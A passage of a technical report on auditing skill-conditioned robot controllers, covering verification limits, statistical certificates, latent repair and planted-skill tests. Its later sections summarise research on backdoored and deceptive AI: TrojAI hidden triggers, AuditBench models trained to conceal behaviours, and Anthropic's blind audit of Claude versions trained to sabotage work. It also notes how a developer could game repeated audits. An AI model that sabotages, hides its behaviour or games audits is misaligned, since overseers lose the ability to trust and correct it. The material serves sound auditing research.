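Because the steering limits allow for every latent at every step, the proof holds even if the latent keeps changing. A proof of this kind for skills would cover a high-level controller that switches latents freely, but it might fail for skills that are safe only when the latent stays constant. To prove safety for constant latents, an auditor can treat the latent z as a part of the state that never changes.

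During training, both latent coordinates ranged from −1 to 1, but the proof covers only −0.8 to 0.8. Katz and colleagues excluded the outer 36% of the training latents because the generator often produced images with artifacts near the edges. This is reasonable when the generator replaces a camera, since a real camera would not produce those artifacts, and the cut hardly affected how well the generator matched the training images. But a skill latent is a real input to the robot, and an auditor wants to find strange behavior near the edges.

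The same cut would remove much more of a higher-dimensional space, leaving only 2.8% of the volume of a sixteen-dimensional cube. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) builds its latent regions from samples within two standard deviations of the mean. Applying that limit to each of sixteen Gaussian coordinates would exclude about half of all draws but still include the mildest unsafe skill in the example. A cut is safe only if the robot's software rejects every latent outside the proved region.

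Geng and colleagues removed the latent from the generator, which made the bounds on the safety margin 1.9 to 69 times narrower on four simulated systems. An auditor of skills can't do the same, because the audit has to examine the latent.

More frequent control also makes the proof harder. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) verified 90% of the cells for the same aircraft with one steering decision per second, 76% with ten and none with 100. The program rounds the range of states outward to whole cells at every step, and these errors add up, even though frequent steering should help a real aircraft. The G1's controller makes 50 decisions per second.

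*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reduces the rounding by combining several control steps into one large network. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replaced the controller in each cell with a linear formula plus an error margin. Their method verified 84% of the cells for continuous steering, provided the margins were correct, but standard tools could not check the margins in about 80% of the cells.

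### What verification tools can handle

Network size is no longer the main obstacle to these proofs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on networks with up to 138 million parameters, more than four times as many as BFM-Zero's policy has. The second-placed tool was written in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. The competition's tests check a network by itself, without a robot or aircraft responding to its output. The test most like an audit of a latent space uses image generators with up to 68 million parameters but has only five effective input dimensions.

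Closed-loop tests are much smaller. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 benchmarks, none with more than 12 state variables. One tool, CORA, took 33 seconds to prove that a simulated quadrotor reaches its target height and stays there during a five-second flight. CORA failed on a spacecraft docking task with only four state variables, where the simulated runs looked stable but the calculated range of states kept growing. For a cart balancing a pole, CORA needed a starting region 40% as wide as the original in each of four dimensions, or less than 3% of the original volume.

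Whether a proof succeeds can also depend on how the equations represent time. When Akinwande and colleagues modeled the quadrotor's motion in discrete steps, none of the tools they tested, including CORA, could complete the proof.

Training can make a controller easier to verify. In a navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on ranges of states instead of single points. Developers of skill-conditioned policies could similarly try training on ranges of latents.

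### Why a 256-dimensional latent is much harder

Dividing all 256 of BFM-Zero's latent coordinates creates far too many cells, as it does in coverage testing, and a proof has to divide the robot's states as well. A program can choose which coordinates to split, but this helps only if most of them hardly affect the danger. Many tools also work with boxes, while BFM-Zero's latents lie on a sphere of radius 16. The smallest box around that sphere has corners 256 units from the center, so most of the box is latents that the robot never receives. The auditor can add the rescaling step to the network, but the program then has to bound that calculation too.

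Long rollouts make the bounds wider. Suppose that the G1's controller removes 2% of the robot's lean at each of 500 steps. The lean almost disappears, but a program that bounds the lean and the correction separately would multiply its range by 1.02 at each step, or by about 20,000 over the rollout. The program must also consider four cases at each step if each foot may or may not have touched the ground. Following the cases separately would produce about a million combinations after ten steps, or a fifth of a second. Merging them avoids this but widens the range.

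The equations must also match the real robot. As the BFM-Zero experiment without penalties showed, a controller can perform well in simulation but be highly unstable on hardware. An auditor can allow for errors in the physics by adding a range of possible disturbances at each step, but a realistic range for foot contact may make the bounds too wide to prove anything.

A simpler learned model of the robot's motion would be easier to analyze, but *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) notes that a guarantee for such a model is not immediately useful for the true system. According to *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025), the auditor also needs guarantees that the learned model correctly represents the dangerous regions and the motion.

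A more realistic goal is to prove a limited property, such as bounds on the joint targets, for a few latent directions around one skill. This would be useful if the high-level controller could send only the latents covered by the proof.

### A statistical certificate

A *statistical certificate* is a weaker guarantee that puts an upper limit on the unsafe-skill probability, with a stated confidence. The 3/n bound is the simplest example. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to importance sampling. A *viable initial set* is a set of starting conditions from which a system should meet its specification. Engineers often calculate the set with a simplified model, so the system may fail from some of them in a more accurate simulation.

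The method first looks for a region where failures are likely. It then draws a share α of its samples from that region and the rest from the ordinary distribution, so no importance weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With N new independent samples, the upper limit is

ε = Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

Here Z̄ is the average of the weighted results, V is their variance, and β is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. The last term protects against failures the sample missed. It does not depend on how well the auditor chose the region, so the limit stays valid even if that region leaves out many failures.

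Dietrich and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadrotor that had 12 state variables and had to stay within a range of heights. With a million samples and β set to one in a million, the limit on the failure probability was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for ordinary random sampling. The true probability was about 0.0137.

The weighted method loses its advantage when failures are very rare. In the sixteen-dimensional example, suppose the auditor draws 15% of a million latents from the prior shifted to the mildest unsafe skill and the rest from the prior itself. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the probability of drawing an unsafe latent from the prior is about 14 in a million, four times the true value. A million ordinary draws would typically include three unsafe latents, which gives a limit of about 8 in a million. The weighted method gives a tighter limit only after about nine million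 rollouts, when ordinary sampling would have found about 30 unsafe latents. Importance sampling can estimate this probability to within 10% from about 510 rollouts, but certifying a similar figure takes millions.

The extra rollouts protect against missing an unsafe region. In the earlier variant with a second unsafe region, the limit of 14 in a million still holds, but the estimate from 510 rollouts was half the true value.

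An intermediate approach uses proofs to bound the probability of failure. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) used verification tools to find every action that an aircraft's collision-avoidance network could choose in each cell of the state space. They then assumed the worst of those actions and, for each random outcome, the worst cell the aircraft could reach. This gives an upper limit on the collision probability without relying on random sampling, but the limit is valid only if the model of possible outcomes and their probabilities is correct.

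### What each guarantee assumes

| | Proof | Statistical certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Every latent in the region is safe | The unsafe-skill probability is below a limit, with stated confidence |
| Access to the policy | Its structure and weights | The ability to run it |
| Physics | Equations that include every possible error | Rollouts that represent real use |
| Latents | Software that keeps them inside the region | A known distribution, with independent draws |
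| Danger | An exact definition | A judge that catches every unsafe rollout |

A certificate can be obtained without a simulator. An auditor could run 1,000 random skills on a real G1 in about three hours, plus the time for resets. If all were safe, the 3/n bound would apply to the real robot under those test conditions. But testing unknown skills on hardware has its own risks, and lowering the bound to a few millionths would take months.

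A proof also depends on the verification software. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but real networks use rounded numbers, which can matter when a result is very close to the threshold. Ladner and colleagues therefore use a separate category for counterexamples that work only within a tolerance of 0.0001. The competition also includes a benchmark for testing the verifiers themselves, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 15 times the reward for a correct one.

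The difference between the two guarantees matters most for sabotage. A certificate that dangerous skills occupy at most a millionth of the latent space could still be correct if someone had planted one in a billionth of it. A valid proof over every latent the robot accepts would rule out such a skill. If the skill were present, an attempted proof would leave at least the cell containing it undecided.

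## Skills in use: controllers, sequences and repair

The unsafe-skill probability describes latents drawn at random from the prior. In use, a high-level controller picks latents that help with a task, and these can be far more dangerous than random ones.

In the sixteen-dimensional example, suppose a controller's latents have the same spread as the prior but are centered two units along the diagonal, toward the unsafe region. Each coordinate then averages 0.5 instead of 0. This shift is too small to notice in a single latent, but averages over a long log would reveal it. The average severity is now 2, so a latent is unsafe if it is 2.5 standard deviations above the average instead of 4.5. The chance of an unsafe latent rises from 3.4 in a million to 0.6%, so a fleet that makes a million skill calls a day would go from about three unsafe calls to about 6,200.

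Ordinary optimization can cause a shift like this. Suppose a planner draws 1,000 latents from the prior, predicts how well each would perform the task, and sends the best one. Suppose also that the task score is a standard Gaussian, like severity, and has a correlation of 0.6 with it, since fast skills may both finish sooner and hit harder. The latents the planner sends then have an average severity of about 1.9, and about one in 1,000 is unsafe, even though the planner never uses the severity score.

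Limiting the length of the latents, as Peng and colleagues do by using a sphere, only partly helps, because a controller can still pick latents from the same small patch of the sphere on every call.

The controller also changes the states in which skills start. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (Ki, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies latents that each describe one short change of state instead of a whole skill. In a simulated task with a cube, the researchers took latents the robot could carry out in one state and searched for actions that would achieve the same change from other states. In 73% of cases, they found no actions that came close enough. Latents between two achievable ones could also be unachievable. A controller trained only to maximize predicted value can therefore pick a latent the robot cannot carry out, and the robot does something else. The researchers measured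 feasibility, not harm, but an auditor who tested that latent only in the state where it was achievable would not have seen what the robot does instead.

### Safe alone, unsafe in sequence

Suppose, using invented numbers, that running at full speed tips the G1's trunk 15 degrees forward, that bowing tips it another 20 degrees, and that the robot falls if the total exceeds 30. An auditor who tests each skill from a standing start will find both safe. But if a controller switches from running to bowing without a pause, the trunk reaches 35 degrees and the robot falls. The opposite order may be harmless, because the robot can straighten up before it gains speed.

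Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible. A thousand latents form a million ordered pairs and a billion sequences of three, and the timing of each switch also matters. Random sampling can still bound the chance of an unsafe sequence. If 1,000 random three-skill sequences are all safe, the 3/n bound puts that chance at no more than 0.3%, provided later sequences come from the same distribution and use the same timing.

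To prove that sequences of any length are safe, an auditor would need to find a set of starting states from which every permitted skill is safe. The auditor would also need to show that the robot is back in that set whenever the controller is allowed to switch skills. In the example, the auditor could add a rule that the G1 must slow to a walk before it bows.

In *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026), a software agent chains learned manipulation skills to complete longer tasks. Its failures commonly follow a dropped object, a drawer pushed closed, or a skill that starts outside the conditions it was trained for. In these cases the agent failed to complete the task, but the failure was not necessarily dangerous.

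Switching the latent sometimes has no effect. Most discovery methods hold one latent for a whole training episode, and Cathomen and colleagues found that a policy trained this way tends to continue its first skill even after the latent changes. They suspect that the policy infers the skill from the robot's current state and stays in whatever position has been earning reward. Their robot stayed responsive when they drew a new skill several times per episode. An operator who plans to stop a running robot by sending the latent for standing still should test that latent while the robot is running, because a test from a standing start would not reveal the problem.

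### Safety-Aware Skill Discovery

*Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, by Kim, Kwon and colleagues, was an early attempt to learn a whole space of skills that are safe to chain. They first presented it in 2022 as *Safety-Guaranteed Skill Discovery for Robot Manipulation Tasks*. The later title is more accurate, because the method relies on a learned estimate of risk and doesn't prove that the skills are safe.

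They simulated AMBIDEX, a robot with two arms and 14 joints, at a table with a box on it. The robot was to discover ways of pushing, grasping, flipping and rotating the box. A state counted as unsafe if it broke any of five limits:

- a joint went beyond 95% of its physical range
- a joint turned faster than 10 radians per second
- a contact force on the robot reached 100 newtons
- a hand moved faster than 2 meters per second
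- the box left the area that the robot could reach

One violation made the whole episode unsafe. The *safety rate* is the share of episodes without any.

The discovery reward was the one from LSD, which favors large movements. To counter its dangers, Kim and colleagues trained a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the risk of a future violation if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its policy:

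Q(s,a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′,a′)]

I(s) is 1 if the state breaks a limit and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives distant violations less weight. If γ were 0.99, a certain violation ten steps ahead would give a risk of 0.90, and one 200 steps ahead would give 0.13. The policy then maximizes

Q_skill − λ(Q − ε)

where Q_skill is the expected discovery reward and ε is the acceptable risk. The weight λ rises while the estimated risk is above ε and falls toward zero when it is below.

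Each training episode chained three random skills of 100 steps each, so the critic learned about violations that happen because one skill follows another. Kim and colleagues ran 16,000 simulated robots in parallel, and training took less than 12 hours on one graphics processor.

Random sequences of skills kept pushing the box out of reach and exceeding the force limit without the critic, but with it the robot handled the box within the limits. The safety rate stayed almost constant when the researchers changed how long each skill lasted. It gradually declined but remained above 90% when they ran sequences for longer than the 300 steps used in training.

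They then trained high-level controllers to move the box to a target position, turn it to a target orientation, or do both. The controllers were rewarded only for getting the box closer to the target. Safety rates were almost zero on all three tasks when the controllers used unconstrained skills. Controllers that used the constrained skills were much safer and also learned faster, perhaps because they had fewer useless movements to try.

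A rate of 90% is a large improvement on zero, but one episode in ten still breaks a limit. The gradual decline also matters for a robot that works all day. If each skill carried an independent 1% risk, 97% of three-skill sequences would be safe, but only 90% of ten-skill sequences and 37% of hundred-skill sequences. All these tests were in simulation, and none of the five limits involves a person.

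### Other ways to build a safer space

Kim and colleagues had to write down every danger in advance. *Do's and Don'ts*, which learns from example videos, and *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, which learns from preferences, reduce that burden. Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, kept hand-written limits but trained on a real four-legged robot, with a method called URSA. Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, used a few dozen labeled clips. The methods differ in what the overseer has to provide, and the experiments measured different things:

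| Work | The overseer supplies | The experiments measured |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Five coded limits | Episodes without a violation |
| *Do's and Don'ts* | Usually eight videos, half good and half bad | Safe and hazardous areas visited, task reward |
| *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* | Choices between pairs of clips | Goals reached, cost of entering hazards |
| Grillotti and colleagues | A definition of safe states | Variety of movement, task reward, recovery from damage |
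| Cathomen and colleagues | A reward for stable posture, plus penalties | Unwanted contacts, collisions under a controller |
| Luan and colleagues | About 40 clips marked good, neutral or bad | Share of visited areas that were safe, task scores |

*Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* directly tests skills under a controller. In a simulated round room with four hazardous areas, the controller learned to reach random goals by choosing a new skill at every step. Its reward did not account for the hazards. With skills from LSD, it reached 99.5% of goals at an average safety cost of 12.0. Skills shaped by preferences nearly halved the safety cost, to 6.7, and the controller still reached 98.5% of goals, but it also still entered hazards. Another preference-based method cut the safety cost to 3.9 but reached only 69% of goals.

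Most of those preferences came from a program that applied a known reward. With only 40 preferences, the skills were no better aligned than those of LSD. The researchers also trained a reward model on 1,400 of their own judgments, which took an hour to collect, and got similar but noisier results. In a follow-up, *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) replaced comparisons with labels such as "running" or "irrelevant". They show that with more kinds of behavior, a comparison is less likely to provide information about any particular relevant kind, while a label stays equally informative.

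Luan and colleagues also use labels, but they multiply METRA's reward by a weight between 0 and 2. The weight is low when the state is close, in METRA's latent space, to clips marked bad and high when it is close to clips marked good. On one task with a simulated four-legged ant, 96.9% of the floor squares that the skills visited were safe, compared with 20.4% for METRA. On another, the figures were 80.9% and 23.9%. On the second task, labels from people worked about as well as labels from a program.

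These percentages count each visited square equally, whether one skill crosses it once or every skill crosses it, so they don't give the probability that a skill is unsafe. They also varied greatly between tasks. In an environment with scattered hazards, only 37% of visited squares were safe even with an ideal hand-designed weight. Because the weight never falls below zero, a step through a hazard earns little reward but is never penalized. A skill might therefore cut across a narrow hazard if going around it takes longer.

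Luan and colleagues, like *Do's and Don'ts*, report a score that adds one for each safe square visited and subtracts one for each hazardous square. A set of skills that visits 100 safe squares and 40 hazardous ones scores the same as one that visits 60 safe squares and no hazardous ones, so an auditor would need the two counts separately.

In the study by Cathomen and colleagues, a style reward for posture reduced the share of time steps in which the robot's thighs touched something from 4.04% to 0.03%. The researchers then trained controllers to walk to targets up to 15 meters away over rough ground, using several sets of skills that had all been trained with the style reward and penalties. When METRA had shaped position and heading as separate parts of the latent, collisions of the robot's body ended 59% of episodes. When METRA had shaped them together, collisions ended 38% of episodes,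 with wide variation between training runs. With METRA for position and DIAYN for heading, collisions ended only 1.2% of episodes, and the robot reached 80% of its targets. With DIAYN alone, the robot had almost no collisions but reached only 3% of its targets. An auditor therefore can't assume that a safety term in skill training will keep the robot safe when a controller uses those skills.

Grillotti and colleagues ran URSA on a real Unitree A1 robot and collected five hours of experience. A person defined which states were safe, mainly those in which the robot stayed upright, and URSA added a skill to its collection only if the robot was in a safe state at the time. The value of a cost critic also had to stay at or below zero for every skill. This value adds up costs over time, so if safe states have negative costs, a long safe stretch can offset a brief unsafe moment.

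The robot could later use its collection of skills to cope with damage. After the researchers disabled a back leg, it tried different skills and recovered within eight attempts. However, this means a damaged robot may start using latents it rarely used before, when earlier safety tests no longer match its body. An auditor could repeat part of the audit with each leg disabled in turn.

### Forbidding part of the space

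The simplest repair after an audit finds an unsafe skill is to make the software reject that latent and its neighbors, but in high dimensions this can leave almost all the unsafe latents available. Suppose an auditor finds the mildest unsafe skill in the sixteen-dimensional example and forbids every latent within one unit of it. A typical unsafe latent is nearly four units away, because it differs in the fifteen directions that don't affect severity. The forbidden ball contains fewer than one in a million of the unsafe latents.

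If the auditor knows the direction of the danger, a flat cut works much better. Forbidding every latent with a severity above 4.0 removes all the unsafe skills and leaves a margin. This rejects only 32 latents in a million under the prior, but the rate can be higher in use. The controller whose latents are centered two units toward the danger would lose 2.3% of its calls, about three-quarters of which would have been safe.

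The software also needs a rule for handling rejected latents. If it substitutes the nearest permitted one, a controller that benefits from high severity will often operate at the border of the permitted region. A small error in the border's position then matters much more than it would if latents were chosen at random.

A controller may also be able to produce the forbidden behavior by chaining permitted latents. For instance, BFM-Zero lifted the shutter with a sequence of latents, and blocking any one of them would probably not have prevented the lift. However, many latents are dangerous only in some situations. Running is fine in an empty hall, so banning it only near people or stairs would preserve more useful skills than banning it everywhere.

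### Filtering the actions

A *safety filter* changes any action that would break a limit, without changing the latent. For policies that choose actions at random, *CS-Pi* (2026) describes two basic approaches. One replaces the action with the nearest safe one, which the policy might hardly ever have chosen and which may make the task fail. The other draws new actions until one is safe. This produces actions the policy would plausibly choose, but takes too long when safe actions are rare. If 1% of actions are safe, the filter needs 100 draws on average, and the G1's controller has only 20 milliseconds per decision. Redrawing doesn't work for a deterministic policy, which would produce the same action every time.

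A filter also has to act early enough. If the G1 runs at 3 meters per second and can slow down by at most 2 meters per second each second, it needs 2.25 meters to stop. A filter that checks only whether the next action causes contact would react too late. More advanced filters calculate whether the robot could still avoid the danger after taking the action.

The filter can protect only against dangers that someone has specified. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, note that most existing filters handle particular constraints, so engineers must redesign or retrain them when the requirements change. Their filter accepts a constraint written in ordinary language. It reduced violations in tasks such as wiping a table and stacking blocks, but only partly transferred to constraints not in its training. *AnySafe* (2025) instead lets the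 user supply images of states to avoid. Either approach would let an overseer add a danger to the filter soon after an audit finds it.

Every correction also puts the robot in a state the policy would not have reached by itself, possibly one that did not occur in training. For instance, a filter that stops an arm in mid-swing could upset a walking robot's balance. The auditor should therefore test the skills again with the filter on.

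### Restricting the controller

An operator can limit the controller to a short list of approved latents. Twelve latents give only 144 ordered pairs, counting repeats, and 1,728 sequences of three. An auditor could run every pair 1,000 times in simulation, varying the starting state and switching time. At 20 seconds per run, this comes to 33 days of simulated movement, which parallel simulators can complete much faster.

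Restricting a robot to a list of audited skills removes every other skill, including some that would have improved safety. For example, Li and colleagues needed a different latent to keep the G1 balanced under extra weight, and a restricted robot might not have one available. The listed skills can still be dangerous in situations the auditor did not test, such as with an unfamiliar load or in a longer sequence.

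A looser restriction, which preserves more variety, lets the controller choose only among k latents freshly drawn from the prior. Its choice can be unsafe only if at least one of the k is unsafe, so the risk per call is at most k times the unsafe-skill probability, no matter how badly the controller chooses. In the sixteen-dimensional example, the limit with ten candidates is 34 in a million. For the planner with 1,000 candidates, it is 0.34%. On a real robot, the unsafe-skill probability has to apply to the states in which the controller chooses.

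Ki and colleagues restrict their controller differently, by training it on combinations of state and latent that appear in recorded data. This makes it less likely to select a physically impossible behavior, but the behavior it selects can still be harmful because the recordings can include failures.

### Retraining and auditing again

Retraining can remove a danger from the policy itself, so nobody has to block it later, but it may also remove useful skills. For example, one limit used by Kim and colleagues keeps the box within reach, and they note that it would not suit a robot that has to throw things. Luan and colleagues found "dead zones", safe areas behind a hazard that none of the learned skills visited. After passing a hazard, the highest-reward path continues in the direction of z rather than turning in behind it. Neither an ideal hand-designed weight nor increasing the latent from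 two dimensions to four solved this.

Retraining can also replace one dangerous behavior with another. If the new training penalizes the G1 whenever its trunk touches the floor, the robot might learn to fall onto its hands instead, which would avoid the penalty but could still injure someone.

A map of the latent space no longer applies after retraining, because all the skills share one network and a change meant for one skill can alter any of them. With METRA, a second training run can also learn the same skills but assign them to different latents, because the reward stays the same if φ and z rotate together.

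Suppose retraining only rotates the danger in the sixteen-dimensional example instead of removing it, so that severity now equals the first coordinate. The skill that used to be the mildest unsafe one now has a severity of 1.125 and easily passes a retest. The unsafe-skill probability is still 3.4 in a million, but the unsafe latents are in a different place, so the forbidden regions and approved lists from the first audit are now wrong. Continuing training from the old weights will usually change less than starting again, but the auditor has to check this.

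Rerunning the old unsafe latents is still worthwhile because it is quick and may show that the repair failed. Passing this test is little evidence that the rest of the space is safe. To test the rest, the auditor needs to sample new random latents, run a new search, and restart the count for the 3/n bound.

Repeated audits create a further problem if the developer keeps retraining until a version passes. Suppose that 0.1% of random skills are unsafe and that retraining never changes this. An audit of 1,000 random rollouts has a 37% chance of finding no unsafe skills. Over five versions, there is a 90% chance that at least one passes, and the developer would release that version.

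To allow for repeated attempts, the auditor can set a maximum number in advance and apply a stricter standard to each. With five attempts, a 1% chance of error per attempt keeps the total chance of error at or below 5%. The upper bound after n safe rollouts then becomes 4.6/n instead of 3/n. The auditor should also draw new latents for every attempt and keep them from the developer until the new version is finished. Otherwise, the developer could train the policy to behave safely on just the latents in the test.

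## Testing whether an audit finds what is there

If auditors report no unsafe skills in the G1's latent space, either there are none or the auditors missed them. A *planted-skill test* measures how often auditors miss unsafe skills. One team trains known unsafe skills into a controller and keeps a list of them. Another team audits the controller without seeing the list, and the two teams then compare the audit's findings with the list.

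### Planting the skills

To plant a skill, the first team picks a region of latents and changes the training reward inside it, for example by rewarding the G1 for falling. On BFM-Zero's sphere, the region could be every latent within some angle of a chosen center. The team has to calculate that angle from the probability it wants a random latent to have of landing in the region, because intuition about angles is unreliable in 256 dimensions. A region covering one millionth of the sphere extends about 73 degrees from its center. One that extends only ten degrees has a probability below 10⁻¹⁹⁰, so random sampling would never land in it.

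The team should vary three properties, because each one makes trouble for a different audit method:

- **Probability.** A test of 1,000 random rollouts has a 63% chance of including a skill that occupies a thousandth of the space, but only a 0.1% chance for a millionth.
- **How gradually severity rises.** For a gradual skill, the team pays the robot to lean further as the latent gets closer to the region, which gives a search a slope to follow. For a sudden skill, the robot walks normally right up to the border, as in the needle version of the sixteen-dimensional example.
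- **Starting state.** Some skills should work from an ordinary standing start, and others only when the robot is, say, getting up off the floor. If 1% of the auditors' starts meet that condition, a skill that occupies a thousandth of the space appears in only one random rollout in 100,000.

Five probabilities, two kinds of slope and two starting conditions make 20 combinations, each with one skill. The team should spread the skills over several controllers, since those in the same network may share quirks that make them all easy or all hard to find. It should also include controllers with no planted skills and not tell the auditors how many skills to expect. Before the audit, it has to run latents from each region to confirm that its skill works. Otherwise, the auditors could be blamed for missing a skill that the controller never learned.

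### What 18 out of 20 means

Suppose the auditors find 18 of the 20 skills. The 95% interval for their true find rate runs from about 68% to 99%. At a rate of 68%, they would find 18 or more only about 2.5% of the time, and at 99%, they would find 18 or fewer about as rarely. Even if they found all 20, they could only conclude with 95% confidence that their miss rate is below about 14%. To lower that limit to 5%, they would have to find 59 out of 59.

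These figures apply only to skills like those planted, in the same mix. If every planted skill had been gradual and common, the same auditors might have found all 20. The report should therefore also state which skills they missed. Suppose both were sudden skills with a probability of one in a million, and no others of that kind were planted. The auditors would then have found none of that kind. Two skills are too few to settle much, since the true find rate could still be as high as 84%, so the next test should plant more of them.

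The score also has to count false alarms, or auditors could get full marks by calling every latent unsafe. Suppose one audit misses two skills and raises 10 false alarms, while another misses none and raises 60. If each miss and each false alarm adds one penalty point, the first audit is better, with 12 points against 60. If each miss adds 50 points instead, the first audit's total rises to 110 and the second is better. A finding that isn't on the list may still be correct, because the controller can have unsafe skills that nobody planted, so the planting team should rerun it before calling it a false alarm.

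### Hidden behavior in a simulated vehicle

The nearest published test on a simulated robot appears to come from TrojAI, a US intelligence research program on hidden behaviors in neural networks. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheeled agent that drives to a target and avoids an obstacle while other objects wander around. For some agents, the testers reversed the training reward whenever those objects took up particular positions, such as flanking the vehicle. These agents drove at the obstacle when the objects were in those positions and behaved correctly otherwise. The test doesn't give a find rate for planted skill latents, because the trigger is something the robot senses, not a skill latent.

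Outside teams wrote programs to tell altered agents from clean ones. The eight programs that performed well enough for a detailed analysis had, on average, about a 95% chance of ranking a random altered agent as more suspicious than a random clean one. They were less accurate on agents that were good at their ordinary task. In one version of the environment, accuracy was 84% for agents that succeeded in at least 98.5% of runs and 94% for the rest. This task was easier than auditing skills because the programs only had to detect whether an agent had been altered, not predict what it would do or when, and the teams had received example networks of both kinds.

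Weakly planted behaviors can be much harder to detect. In a TrojAI test on language models, the four best programs perfectly separated clean models from models that showed the planted behavior more than 95% of the time when triggered. On 12 models with less reliable behaviors, the results varied widely, and the worst result was close to guessing. In another test on question-answering models, the programs did almost as well on weak behaviors as on strong ones. A skill test should therefore include some skills that go wrong in only, say, 30% of rollouts.

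### The same behavior planted four ways

Experiments on language models provide more direct evidence about how well auditors find planted behaviors. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviors, such as flattering the user or inventing citations. They combined two methods of teaching each behavior with two methods of training the model not to admit it, which gave 56 models. An AI agent then audited every model 16 times with each of several sets of tools. It could make ten guesses per audit, and one correct guess counted as success.

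Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behavior from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. Both groups had the same 14 behaviors, so changing how the behaviors were planted was enough to cut the success rate by more than half. The most successful tool overall, which fed the model many varied openings to continue, raised the average from 35.5% to 58.0%, but no tool improved success on the hardest group by more than 2.1 percentage points. A team that plants skills in a robot controller should also use more than one method, such as including some skills from the start of training and adding others to a finished controller.

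The agent also missed behaviors when it had the evidence. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for flattery even though it had summaries that described the behavior directly. In a skill audit, stored rollouts can show where a miss happened. The auditors need a better search if they never ran a latent from the planted region, and a better judge if they ran one and the judge passed it even though the robot fell.

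### Anthropic's blind audit of saboteurs

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested its own audit in a similar way in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two were benign, and three had been trained to sabotage work at Anthropic by deleting data, breaking code or giving unhelpful answers. To create the training examples, the researchers instructed a model to commit sabotage, then removed the instruction and the model's private reasoning from the transcripts. They asked for blatant sabotage for one version and subtle sabotage for the other two. One of the subtle saboteurs also trained on invented documents that described its sabotage and gave a motive for it. None of the three learned to evade an audit.

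An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations using the settings of a real pre-release audit. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge the five models without knowing which were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

On its own, the automated agent exposed only the blatant saboteur. It almost always flagged sabotage by the other two in its notes on individual conversations, but this evidence got lost in the overall report and the average scores. The benign models also misbehaved in scattered ways, so the averages looked similar. The researcher caught the subtle saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning behavior. Averages over thousands of G1 rollouts could hide a single dangerous skill in the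 same way, especially if the robot often stumbles while performing ordinary skills.

Finding three out of three gives a 95% interval of 29% to 100% for the detection rate, which is encouraging but very imprecise. The result also applies only to open sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues expect much more difficulty with models whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes, or that behave well when they notice a test. A dangerous robot skill could also look like an honest mistake if it placed a foot slightly wrong near a staircase and nowhere else.

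### Same behavior, different internals

Two models can also pass the same tests and still differ in how close they are to harmful behavior. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, built small language models that matched their safety-trained originals on behavioral tests. A check that only read the models' internal activity didn't distinguish them either. But when the researchers intervened on the internals, the altered models complied with harmful requests far more easily than the originals.

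The altered models prove that such a gap is possible, but not that ordinary training produces it. The researchers ran the same checks on four released safety-trained models and found no large gap, though one had a smaller gap.

A robot's controller might pass an audit but become dangerous if someone later changes it, for instance by retraining it lightly for a new task or compressing it to run on a smaller computer. Two controllers might both pass 1,000 random rollouts, yet only one might become dangerous after a small change. An auditor with access to the weights could make the same small changes to both and compare how many skills become unsafe, which isn't possible using only rollouts of the unchanged controllers.

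### Scoring a probability estimate

An estimate of the unsafe-skill probability is rarely exactly right, so a test has to measure how wrong it is and in which direction. If the estimate is too low, a developer may release a dangerous controller. If it is too high, the developer may waste time on unnecessary checks and retraining. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that lets the user set the cost of each kind of error. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the penalty is

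q^(α−2) · ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from q to p

The factor in front makes the same relative error cost about the same whether the event is rare or very rare. The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, which happens when a method finds no examples. The exponent α sets the balance between the two kinds of error. With ε small enough to ignore, the penalties are:

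| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 times too high | 16.2 | 3.6 |
| 100 times too low | 16.2 | 94.4 |

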